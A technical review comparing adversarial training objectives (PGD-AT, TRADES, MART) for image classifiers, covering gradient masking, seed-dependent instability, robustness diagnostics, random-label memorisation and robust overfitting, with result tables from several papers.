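PGD-AT with a margin attack, which has a label-based outer loss, shows attack-specific overfitting. It has the highest accuracy of all six combinations under margin-loss PGD, both with and without extra images. Under the full set of attacks it loses 5.9 and 6.4 points, the largest drops in the grid, and with the extra images it ranks last.

Gowal and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of gradient masking. Keeping the margin attack but using the TRADES outer loss cuts the drops to 3.2 and 3.6 points, so matching reduced the problem here. The result also raises doubts about Robey and colleagues' later proposal that attacks should maximise this margin, because a loss that describes errors perfectly can still be a poor objective for ten steps of PGD during training.

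Shortening the training attack can have a similar effect. Pang and colleagues tested a version of PGD-AT that keeps the label-based outer loss but stops the attack early while making each adversarial example. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and hardly changed accuracy under PGD-10, from 53.58% to 53.22%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%, so testing with PGD-10 alone would have missed most of this loss of robustness.

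MART produced the largest gap between accuracy under weaker and stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues used it to train a WRN-70-16, a network about seven times as large, with the extra images. It scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under their full set of attacks. A TRADES network of the same size scored 67.16% under 40-step PGD and 65.87% under the full set, so ranking the two by PGD accuracy would have put the less robust network first. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the TRADES network also used weight averaging and a different activation function.

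MART's boosted cross-entropy is at least as likely as its matching term to have caused the drop. TRADES relies more heavily on matching but dropped much less. The boosted cross-entropy penalises the strongest wrong class, as a margin loss does, so the margin-attack results in the grid are also a reason to suspect it. Settling the question would require training a MART network without one of the two terms.

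### How much clean accuracy to give up

TRADES is more robust than PGD-AT but less accurate on clean images, so part of its lead could come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. The parameter β controls that tradeoff. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 44.68% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%. The choice of β therefore changed robust accuracy by about six points, several times the one-point gap between TRADES and PGD-AT.

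PGD-AT has no β, but a developer can similarly trade clean accuracy for robustness by training against larger perturbations than the test allows. Gowal and colleagues tried this, testing every network at the usual budget of 8/255. PGD-AT trained at 9.6/255 reached 51.81% robust accuracy and 83.60% clean accuracy, while TRADES trained at 8/255 reached 51.91% and 82.74%.

One extra setting nearly closed the gap, and PGD-AT kept slightly more clean accuracy. With the extra images, PGD-AT still trailed TRADES by 0.7 points in robust accuracy (58.77% against 59.45%) but was again about a point ahead on clean images. Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger training budget, and suggest that it may already be managing the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On this evidence, much of the TRADES loss's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from a balance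 between the two that PGD-AT can also reach.

### Training settings that matter more than the loss

Rice and colleagues concluded that PGD-AT with early stopping performs as well as TRADES, but Gowal and colleagues concluded that TRADES performs better. They probably disagree because their experimental settings differed.

Pang and colleagues trained both methods under the same conditions and found that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, matters most. Published methods had used three different strengths of it. Pang and colleagues also varied whether batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, used statistics from the current batch ("train" mode) or stored averages ("eval" mode) while the attack was running. Each pair in this table gives accuracy under PGD-10 and then under AutoAttack, for a budget of 8/255.

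| Network | Weight decay | Batch normalisation | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | Train | 52.08 → 48.72 | 54.60 → 50.94 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Train | 56.60 → 52.19 | 57.41 → 53.83 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Eval | 56.04 → 51.93 | 57.45 → 53.80 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | Train | 51.39 → 49.03 | 53.86 → 51.18 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Train | 57.57 → 53.26 | 57.40 → 54.22 |
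| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Eval | 57.04 → 53.14 | 57.91 → 54.39 |

TRADES beats PGD-AT under AutoAttack in every row, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, and trails it on clean images by about the same amount. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 2.9 to 4.2 points to either method, so PGD-AT with a weight decay of 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002.

The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002 and eval mode, while Rice and colleagues trained PGD-AT with 0.0005 and train mode. When Pang and colleagues ran each method with its own settings on a WRN-34-10, PGD-AT scored 52.19% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 51.85%, but TRADES scored higher when both methods used the same settings.

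The drops from PGD-10 to AutoAttack give a second check on attack-specific overfitting, across more networks. TRADES drops less than PGD-AT in all four rows at the higher weight decay, but 0.3 points more in both rows at the lower one. Differences that small could be noise. When Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES on the WRN-34-10 with the budget rounded to 0.031, which should hardly matter, the change in AutoAttack score ranged from a 0.3-point fall to a 0.8-point rise. They selected each network by its accuracy under PGD-10, which could have favoured weights that resist PGD in particular, but neither method's accuracy falls unusually far under AutoAttack.

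Other training choices can affect robust accuracy as much as the loss does. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments with PGD-AT, averaging the weights over the course of training raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, more than switching to TRADES did. Two smoother learning-rate schedules each reduced it by about three points. If even one of these choices varies along with the loss, a comparison can easily rank the losses incorrectly.

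Holding everything else fixed has a drawback too, because the fixed values may suit one method better than the other. Another option is to tune each method separately, with the same number of trials. For example, in the training-budget result, PGD-AT trails by a point in the plain comparison, but one adjustment nearly eliminates the gap.

In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) trained PGD-AT, TRADES and MART networks on CIFAR-10 with and without an extra smoothness penalty, which depends on an estimate of how the training images are distributed. Without data augmentation (random flips and crops), the penalty raised the average of AutoAttack and SPSA accuracy by 6.3 points across the objectives and their variants.

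Kozyra and Reinert then varied the augmentation used with TRADES. Adding the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation and by 1.3 points with flips. With flips and crops, which are standard on CIFAR-10, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2. They suspect that the estimated distribution no longer fits the augmented images, but they haven't isolated the cause. The experiment tests an added penalty and doesn't rank the three objectives, but it shows that a setting shared by both sides of a comparison can change which side does better.

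A high leaderboard rank for TRADES is weak evidence about the loss itself, because leaderboards mix all these influences together. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues used TRADES to raise the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.74% to 57.20% without extra images, and from 59.53% to 65.88% with them. Their record networks also used weight averaging, a smoother activation function and the much larger WRN-70-16 architecture. Without extra images, the best one scored 6.4 points above the plain PGD-AT network in the first comparison, while switching that smaller network to TRADES had added only 1.1 points.

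### Attacks that neither network trained on

AutoAttack includes several attacks that neither objective uses in training, such as the gradient-free Square. In Pang and colleagues' matched runs, TRADES keeps its lead under the full AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues' own attacks all rely on gradients, so gradient masking could in principle have inflated their scores. But the full AutoAttack found no hidden weakness in their record-setting TRADES networks, which scored 57.20% and 65.88% under it, compared with 57.14% and 65.87% under the gradient-based set.

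Gowal and colleagues saw a larger difference on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. A PGD-AT network's accuracy fell from 57.82% under 40-step PGD to 50.08% under the full set of attacks, so its PGD score was misleading. A TRADES network with the same depth and width fell only from 60.17% to 56.83%. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because the TRADES network again had weight averaging and the smoother activation.

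Transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another, also get around masked gradients. Zhang and colleagues ran them on CIFAR-10 against a TRADES network (β = 1) and a PGD-AT network they had trained themselves. On adversarial examples made on an undefended network, TRADES scored 87.60% and PGD-AT 84.39%. On clean images, they scored 88.64% and 85.49%. The attack lowered accuracy by 1.0 points for TRADES and 1.1 for PGD-AT, so the two were about equally robust to it, although Zhang and colleagues present TRADES's higher score under attack as greater robustness.

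They also attacked each network with images made on the other. TRADES kept 70.14% accuracy, a loss of 18.5 points, and PGD-AT kept 66.00%, a loss of 19.5. The two networks faced different adversarial images, so TRADES may resist transfer slightly better, or it may just produce stronger attacks, as Zhang and colleagues also propose. PGD on the TRADES network's own gradients was far more damaging, leaving 49.14% accuracy. If those gradients had been badly masked, transfer would have been the stronger attack.

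There is less evidence for other norms and larger budgets. The matched runs by Pang and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues test networks against L-infinity changes of essentially the same size as those used in training. Gowal and colleagues also report strong results for the Euclidean norm, with 74.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 128/255. Because they trained new networks for that norm, this result shows that their recipe works there too, but not how well a network trained against one kind of change resists another.

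Zhang and colleagues came closer in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a public contest on Tiny ImageNet. Attackers could see only the labels a defence predicted, and each defence faced the five best attacks that other teams had submitted. A defence's score was the average Euclidean size of the smallest change that fooled it. The TRADES entry came first among roughly 2,000 submissions, and attackers needed changes 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. This result would be unlikely if the defence worked only against the attack used to train it. But the entries differed in much more than their loss, so the contest doesn't show whether PGD-AT would have done as well with the same network and effort.

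## Repeated training runs: when TRADES looks more robust than it is

Most comparisons of TRADES with PGD-AT train each network only once or twice, which can reveal a steady difference between the methods but may miss a failure that affects only some runs. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained TRADES networks repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which determines, for example, the initial weights and the order of the training images. On CIFAR-100, some seeds produced networks that did unusually well under PGD-10 and very badly under AutoAttack.

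| CIFAR-100 run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

The unstable network beats the normal one by 4.3 points under PGD-10, but has only about half the normal one's accuracy under AutoAttack. A developer who chose between them by PGD-10 accuracy would keep the less robust one. This is the attack-specific overfitting that critics of matching worry about. The overfitting also extends slightly beyond the training attack, because TRADES trains against PGD that maximizes the KL divergence, while PGD-10 usually maximizes the cross-entropy.

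### How often it happens

The failure depends strongly on β, the weight on the KL term. With β = 1, all ten of Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs were unstable. With a batch size of 256, seven out of ten runs were unstable at β = 3 and none were at β = 6. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made the failure more likely. It was rare on CIFAR-10.

Ten runs per setting is a small number, but the difference between seven unstable runs and none is hard to explain by chance. If β = 3 and β = 6 were equally risky, all seven unstable runs would fall in the same group of ten only about three times in a thousand. The setting with no unstable runs may still fail sometimes, since a setting that failed a quarter of the time would produce ten normal runs in a row about 6% of the time.

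These counts help reconcile the result with the controlled comparisons, where TRADES lost no more accuracy than PGD-AT when the attack got stronger. Those comparisons mostly used CIFAR-10 and one or two TRADES networks per setting, so they were unlikely to include an unstable run. TRADES can also behave normally on CIFAR-100, as half of the table above shows. But a single run at β = 3 would look normal about 30% of the time, and anyone who published that run would have no reason to suspect that most runs at this setting are unstable.

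Researchers do use small values of β, as Zhang and colleagues did in some of their original runs. *SORA* (2026), which compares fast training methods, sets β to 6 for its TRADES baseline because Zhang and colleagues recommended that value for CIFAR-10. But *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) sets it to 1, because PGD-AT has no such weight and tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage. That is a reasonable rule for a fair comparison, but setting β to 1 failed every time on CIFAR-100 under Li and colleagues' conditions. The guide's experiments use larger images and different augmentation, so they may not have had the same failure.

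### Two ways to check the attack

A gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy shows that PGD missed adversarial examples, but not why. Li and colleagues used two diagnostics to examine the attack itself.

One is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attack's loss at the image $x'$ that PGD has reached. FOSC is the largest further increase in the loss that this gradient promises anywhere within the budget:

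$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x')=\max_{\lVert u-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}(u-x')^\top g=\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-(x'-x)^\top g.$$

The second form can be read one pixel at a time. A pixel value that has moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient contributes nothing, while one that has moved by ε in the opposite direction contributes 2ε times the size of its gradient. For an image with two pixels and a gradient of (3, −1), a change of (ε, −ε) has a FOSC of zero, while a change of (ε, ε) has a FOSC of 2ε because the second pixel is at the wrong edge. A FOSC near zero therefore means that PGD can increase the loss little further by following the current gradient within the ε limit.

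Wang, Ma and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network. They made adversarial examples with PGD-10, sorted them into 20 groups by FOSC and measured the network's accuracy on each group. As FOSC decreased, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly. They also varied the step size used in PGD-AT. The step sizes that gave the most robust networks had FOSC values concentrated near zero, but the loss distributions were almost the same for every step size.

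FOSC has two weaknesses as a detector of masked gradients. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a network whose gradients have vanished would get a perfect score. It also scales with the gradient, so multiplying $g$ by ten multiplies FOSC by ten, even if the attack has covered just as much of the available distance. Dividing FOSC by its maximum, $2\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$, would remove this dependence.

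The other diagnostic, step-wise gradient similarity, doesn't depend on the gradient's size. If $g_s$ and $g_t$ are the gradients at two steps of the same attack, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_s,g_t)=\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2\,\lVert g_t\rVert_2}.$$

The average of this over steps and images is close to 1 if PGD keeps moving in the same direction, and close to 0 if each gradient is unrelated to the others. When the gradients are unrelated, the attack keeps changing direction, and ten steps achieve little more than one.

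In Li and colleagues' unstable runs, FOSC rises and the gradients at different steps no longer align. Together, these results rule out the simplest kind of masking, in which large logits push the gradient to zero. The gradients are nonzero and still point toward a higher loss, but following them doesn't reach it.

Low similarity alone would be poor evidence of masked gradients. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing pictures, with a label-based loss on clean and adversarial images. The first network's training budget was 0.1 and the second's was 0.2. At the first step of an attack with a budget of 0.1, the average similarity was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. Yet the second was slightly more robust at that budget (75.3% against 73.0%) and far more robust at 0.2 (68.2% against 8.4%).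 Durgule measured robustness with 20-step PGD and three restarts, without AutoAttack, so some of the second network's lead could come from masked gradients. Even so, similarity seems to depend on the training budget as well as on masking, and a threshold that works for one kind of network may not work for another.

### Signs of overfitting to the KL attack

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient masking. Several observations from the unstable runs suggest that the networks adapted specifically to the KL attack.

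During training, accuracy on adversarial examples rose above accuracy on clean ones, which could not happen if the attack worked. A KL attack sometimes corrects a misclassified image, so a few such cases would be harmless. But adversarial accuracy can exceed clean accuracy only if the attack corrects more images than it spoils, and by then it no longer produces the hard examples that adversarial training needs.

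The gradient of the KL term also spiked, which can happen because its gradient through the clean output is unbounded. The spikes are consistent with an unstable matching term, but they could just as easily result from the jagged loss surface as cause it.

In plots, the loss around individual images was jagged for the unstable networks, much as it was for the ALP network that 1,000 steps of PGD defeated on ImageNet. The unstable networks also had poor accuracy under a stronger attack, and their high FOSC values are what one would expect when PGD climbs such a surface.

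In the most informative experiment, Li and colleagues kept the TRADES outer loss but used a label-based attack to make the adversarial examples for training. The instability disappeared, but clean accuracy fell considerably, from 53.4% to 50.3%. We would expect some loss if the new attack finds harder examples.

### Recovery, noise and weight perturbation

In some unstable runs, the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack opens, persists for a while and then closes with no change to the settings. Li and colleagues call this self-healing.

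Label-based training with one-step attacks can also fail and recover, much faster than training with a matching objective. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that networks which seemed to avoid catastrophic overfitting had fallen into it and recovered within a few batches. The paper explains that a random starting point sometimes lets the one-step attack find a useful direction again, and training on the resulting images repairs the network. Networks trained without random starts also recovered several times.

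Even if a run self-heals, the developer could still end up with a bad network. Instability inflates PGD accuracy, so choosing the weights with the best PGD validation accuracy would tend to select an epoch from before the recovery.

Li and colleagues try to induce the recovery deliberately by monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the training images when it passes a threshold. This plausibly helps because the noise moves the point around which the attack and the loss operate, so a network that has fitted its outputs to the exact perturbations of a ten-step attack would meet slightly different ones. Using a threshold matters because constant noise would probably reduce clean accuracy. However, because the trigger relies on FOSC, it would not fire for a network whose gradients had vanished. Li and colleagues also suggest choosing safer settings, or training again with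 another seed if the gap appears.

Weight perturbation, which often reduces robust overfitting, did not help either. This technique moves the network's weights a short way in the direction that raises the training loss, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This is meant to guide training to a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

Work on one-step training suggests why weight perturbation might fail here. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared a network's collapsed weights with a running average of its weights, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD-10. Weight perturbation targets directions in which the training loss rises steeply,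 so it would miss the problem if a TRADES network becomes unstable by moving along a direction in which that loss is nearly flat. Nobody has measured this for TRADES, so the explanation remains an analogy.

### What the change of attack establishes

Li and colleagues' experiment changed only the attack, so it fills two of the four possible combinations of attack and outer loss. (Both TRADES rows also include cross-entropy on the clean image.)

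| Training attack | Outer loss on the adversarial example | Result on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | KL to the clean output | Many runs unstable at low β |
| Label-based | KL to the clean output | Instability removed |
| KL | Cross-entropy to the label | Not reported |
| Label-based | Cross-entropy to the label (PGD-AT) | Not reported |

In this setting, training a network to match its clean output causes the failure only when the KL attack is also used. This weakens the claim that matching alone makes networks overfit, but it doesn't rule out a fault in TRADES, because the KL attack and the KL penalty are parts of one objective in the original theory. The third row would show whether the KL attack also causes the failure without the matching loss. Gowal and colleagues did train the third row's combination on CIFAR-10, and found it less robust than PGD-AT but with no unusual drop under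 stronger attacks.

The change of attack also altered both the flat start at the clean image and the treatment of misclassified images, and either change could have removed the instability. One could test the first explanation by keeping the KL attack but starting it from several random points across the whole box, and the second by using the label-based attack only on misclassified images.

A label-based attack also doesn't guarantee stability when the outer loss matches outputs. Pan trained CIFAR-10 networks with a one-step attack on the cross-entropy. The outer loss combined clean cross-entropy with two matching terms, one of which was the squared distance between clean and adversarial logits, as in ALP. Half of the runs collapsed. One-step attacks are much weaker than the attacks TRADES normally uses, so this result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. It suggests that stability depends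 on whether the attack remains effective against the network during training, and that using the label is one way to help keep it effective.

### Why would a smaller β be worse?

Li and colleagues found that networks trained with β = 1 were at risk of making adversarial examples harder to find, while β = 6 was the safe setting. Since a larger β puts more weight on matching, the pressure to match cannot explain this result on its own.

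One possible reason a low β would favour masking is that it gives clean accuracy more relative weight, even though it also reduces the reward for matching. Real robustness usually makes a network worse on clean images, while defeating only PGD-10 need not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robust solution has a measured KL of 0.05 but adds 0.30 to the clean loss, while a masked solution has a measured KL of 0.12 and adds nothing. With β = 1, the masked solution adds less to the total loss, at 0.12 against 0.35. With β = 6, the robust solution adds less, at 0.60 against 0.72.

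This argument would also apply to a label-based loss that includes a clean term, such as M-PGD. The arithmetic in the example can give the same result when cross-entropy on the adversarial image replaces the KL term. If this explanation is right, label-based training with a small weight on the adversarial term should also become unstable.

A second candidate is specific to TRADES. In the worked example from the gradient analysis, the KL term made the network less confident about the clean image at β = 6 but not at β = 1. A low β therefore does less to stop the network from growing confident and developing large logits, whose differences change quickly from one point to the next. Penalising the size of the logits at β = 1 would test this, but the test would need to use AutoAttack because small logits can also inflate PGD accuracy.

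The effects of batch size and learning rate suggest that randomness in the weight updates also contributes. Small batches make each update noisier and a large learning rate makes it bigger, so both increase the chance that training jumps or drifts from a robust network to a masked one. This randomness would explain why two runs that differ only in their seed end up so far apart, and perhaps why some runs later recover. It doesn't explain why the masked state exists or why it appears under the KL attack.

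CIFAR-100 is also harder than CIFAR-10. At a clean accuracy of 53.4%, the model misclassifies nearly half of the test images before any attack. The KL attack and the label-based attack differ most on these images, which would fit the result of changing the attack. But a smaller β usually raises clean accuracy, which should leave fewer such images and make the failure rarer, so these images can't be the main reason for the trend in β.

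### The missing PGD-AT runs

Li and colleagues report no PGD-AT runs over the same grid of batch sizes, learning rates and datasets, so the instability can't be called a weakness of TRADES relative to label-based training. If PGD-AT stayed normal in ten out of ten runs at the settings where TRADES fails, that would be strong evidence of such a weakness. If PGD-AT also failed, the settings would be the more likely cause.

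Indirect evidence suggests that PGD-AT is more stable than TRADES. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) finds that one-step training tends to make a network respond to its training perturbations as if they were a backdoor trigger, and that multi-step PGD-AT does not. It suggests that several steps expose the network to a wider variety of directions. But TRADES also trains with several steps, so this can't fully explain why PGD-AT would be more stable.

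Label-based training can have related problems too. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that adversarial training with a large perturbation budget scatters the gradients and slows convergence. In Gowal and colleagues' loss grid, label-based training showed signs of gradient masking when paired with a margin attack. PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 with small batches and a high learning rate may or may not have such problems.

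The network size and learning rate also limit how far the counts generalise. All the networks were ResNet-18s, which are small for robust training, and the WRN models behind most published TRADES results might be more or less stable. Most runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas standard recipes cut it sharply partway through. The smaller updates after a cut should make new failures less likely, but they could also make it harder for an already unstable network to recover. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* found that one-step training recovers less easily when the learning rate is small.

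No independent group appears to have repeated the runs, with or without PGD-AT. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review combined with a testing tool, describes the safety of TRADES's default settings as disputed, citing Li and colleagues as the evidence against it. It tests ten published CIFAR-10 networks but does not retrain TRADES with different seeds. At β = 6, the usual recommendation for CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' counts give little reason for concern. I would be more cautious about a CIFAR-100 result at β = 1 measured only with PGD.

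### Newer audits

Since 2025, several tools have aimed to catch overestimated robustness without running every strong attack on every network. Talluri's tool screens networks by the average length of the loss gradient. Talluri calls this quantity FOSC, but it differs from the FOSC of Wang, Ma and colleagues because it does not depend on where the attack ended. The tool flags a network when the average exceeds 0.1. Talluri chose that threshold to detect at least 92% of 12 configurations already known to mask gradients, so the detection rate is not an independent test. Among the ten published networks, the tool flagged two, with robust accuracies of 60.3% and 43.2%. These were the two least robust of the ten, and less robust networks tend to have larger gradients anyway.

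Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, compare PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. They give wrong labels to a small share of the training images, called canaries, which they choose from images near a decision boundary. After training, they select the canaries that the network has learned to mislabel and use 20-step PGD to look for an allowed change that restores the original label. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% canaries.

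| Training | Robust accuracy on test images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.31% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three networks have similar robust accuracy, but PGD reverses far fewer of the TRADES network's canaries. TRADES may protect its least secure predictions better, or PGD may be less effective against the TRADES network, since masked gradients would also lower the reversal rate. TRADES also learned nearly all of its canaries, probably because it trains on each clean image with its assigned label, so the three percentages in the last column describe different sets of images.

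The order changes with the architecture. On an EfficientNet, another image classifier, PGD reversed 99.0% of the TRADES network's learned canaries and 93.1% of the PGD-AT network's. The audit is useful for finding weak spots that don't show up in an average, but judging masking would require repeating it with an attack that doesn't follow gradients.

At least for one-step training, a better warning sign is the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a longer PGD attack. In Pan's experiments, it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, before accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. Measurements once per epoch did not show this decline. For TRADES, the equivalent would be to compare the KL attack with a longer label-based attack on a few images about every hundred batches.

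Pan also built an automatic repair, which resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops too far. It would not work for Li and colleagues' unstable networks, because their accuracy under PGD-10 rises instead of dropping. Pan saw the same effect with a weaker attack, three-step PGD, under which accuracy rose to 86% after the collapse while PGD-10 was defeating the network. A repair for TRADES would need to be triggered by a measure that the masking doesn't inflate, such as FOSC or accuracy under a short run of a gradient-free attack like Square.

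## Extreme training conditions: random labels, long training and one-step attacks

Li and colleagues' unstable runs show TRADES failing, but there are no matching PGD-AT runs. The harsher conditions of random labels, excessively long training and one-step attacks allow a more even comparison. Each causes at least one of the two objectives to fail, though not always the same one.

### Random labels

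If every training image gets a random label, there is no pattern to learn, and the network can lower its loss only by memorising the labels. Networks do this easily in ordinary training. Adversarial training makes it harder because the network has to give each image's arbitrary label to every allowed perturbation of that image.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares PGD-AT and TRADES on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, using a WRN-28-10, ten attack steps and β = 6 for TRADES. With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, clean and under attack. With random labels, PGD-AT failed to converge, but TRADES reached 99.80% on clean training images and 99.55% under PGD-10. On test images, the TRADES network trained on random labels had 9.79% clean accuracy, about chance level, and 0.15% under attack.

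The 99.55% comes from PGD-10, so masked gradients could account for some of it. Real memorisation is possible in principle if no two training images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other.

The contrast also appeared on CIFAR-100, on other architectures and with a Euclidean budget. On SVHN, TRADES converged without reaching 100%. Dong, Xu and colleagues tried to get PGD-AT to fit random labels by using larger networks, one-step attacks, other optimisers and other learning rates, without success. A smaller budget did work, but only at 1/255; PGD-AT could not memorise random labels at 2/255 or above. At 32/255, neither PGD-AT nor TRADES came close to fitting the training set under attack, even with true labels.

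### Why PGD-AT fails to converge

Dong, Xu and colleagues blame unstable gradients, and they support this with a theorem. Write $C(\theta)$ for the cross-entropy on a clean image with weights θ, and $M(\theta)$ for the highest cross-entropy within the budget. Suppose that moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most $Kd$. Then for any two sets of weights,

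$$\lVert\nabla M(\theta_1)-\nabla M(\theta_2)\rVert\le\lVert\nabla C(\theta_1)-\nabla C(\theta_2)\rVert+2\epsilon K.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The worst image lies within ε of the clean one, so for each of the two sets of weights, the adversarial gradient is within εK of the clean gradient. Together these gaps add 2εK to the bound, and this term does not shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other. A tiny update to the weights can move the attack from one corner of the box to the opposite corner, and the gradient may change abruptly as a result.

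However, an upper bound allows such jumps without showing that they happen. It also doesn't distinguish the two methods. Under a similar assumption about the KL term, the bound for TRADES has 2βεK′ in place of 2εK, and Dong, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how K and K′ compare.

The measurements are more informative. The researchers split the PGD-AT loss into the clean cross-entropy and a remainder $R$, the extra loss that the attack causes. They divided the size of $R$'s gradient by the size of the clean gradient, and did the same for the KL term in TRADES. This ratio was consistently higher for PGD-AT over the first 1,000 updates. They also moved a freshly initialised network's weights a short way in a random direction and attacked the images again. The PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed about as smoothly as the gradient in clean training.

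The gradient analysis suggests why. With $p$ and $q$ for the clean and adversarial outputs as before, and $A(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights,

$$\nabla_\theta R=A(x')^\top(q-p)+\big[A(x')-A(x)\big]^\top(p-y).$$

Early in training, the attack barely changes the output, so $q-p$ is close to zero. Both parts of the KL gradient vanish when $q=p$, which means TRADES starts out close to ordinary training. In PGD-AT, the second term remains because it contains $p-y$, the distance from the label, which stays large for a long time when labels are random.

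The best evidence is a change to the loss itself. Dong, Xu and colleagues trained on

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\gamma\max_{x'}\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y)$$

and raised γ gradually from 0 to 1. By the end this is exactly PGD-AT, yet the network converged on random labels. So a label-based loss can memorise noise within the whole budget if the network learns the clean images first. TRADES gets that head start from its clean cross-entropy, and the experiment gives no reason to credit the matching term. This partly bears out Wu and colleagues' claim that TRADES is easier to optimise, but for a different reason from theirs.

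Little of this carries over directly to ordinary training, where PGD-AT easily fits the true labels at 8/255. It matters more under more extreme conditions. PGD-AT also failed when 80% of the labels were random, and at a budget of 64/255 it failed even with true labels, while TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy.

Memorising random labels need not harm a network permanently. Dong, Xu and colleagues retrained TRADES networks on true labels after the networks had fitted random ones. With plain gradient descent, the retrained networks ended up worse than networks trained from scratch, but the difference almost disappeared with data augmentation, weight decay and momentum.

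### Training for too long

The method that memorises random labels more easily nevertheless suffers less from robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 well past their best epoch. Their results follow, converted from error to accuracy under PGD.

| Training | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

Between their best epoch and the end of training, PGD-AT lost 8.2 points and TRADES lost 6.5. Most of the lead that Zhang and colleagues first reported for TRADES came from comparing an early-stopped TRADES network with a fully trained PGD-AT one. In the table, that comparison gives TRADES a lead of 7.3 points. If both methods stop at their best epoch, PGD-AT leads by 0.9, and if both run to the end, TRADES leads by 0.8.

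Using the same 20-step attack as Zhang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues measured 57.7% robust accuracy for early-stopped PGD-AT, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. They picked the best epoch on the test set, which inflates accuracy, but the effect seems small. On a ResNet-18, choosing the epoch with 1,000 held-out training images gave 53.1% instead of 53.3%.

Long training could also produce attack-specific overfitting if a network slowly adapted to the ten steps of its training attack. Dong, Xu and colleagues report figures that can be used to check this, averaged over three runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the result at the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy, then at the last epoch. Temporal ensembling is their remedy for robust overfitting.

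| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.76 → 84.93 | 52.62 → 44.91 | 47.85 → 41.62 |
| TRADES | 81.34 → 82.70 | 53.25 → 50.48 | 48.86 → 46.73 |
| PGD-AT with temporal ensembling | 82.36 → 82.69 | 55.74 → 54.82 | 50.37 → 49.36 |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 83.66 → 83.89 | 54.93 → 54.04 | 49.40 → 48.77 |

The drop in accuracy from PGD-10 to AutoAttack shrinks from 4.4 points at the best epoch to 3.8 at the end for TRADES, and from 4.8 to 3.3 for PGD-AT. Training for another hundred epochs or so made both networks less robust on test images, but PGD-10 accuracy didn't overestimate their robustness any more than before.

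SVHN is a different story. These are the accuracies at the best epoch.

| Training on SVHN | PGD-10 | PGD-1000 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 54.51% | 52.22% | 46.61% |
| TRADES | 59.50% | 52.78% | 40.36% |
| PGD-AT with temporal ensembling | 59.74% | 57.71% | 51.44% |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 59.81% | 58.24% | 51.45% |

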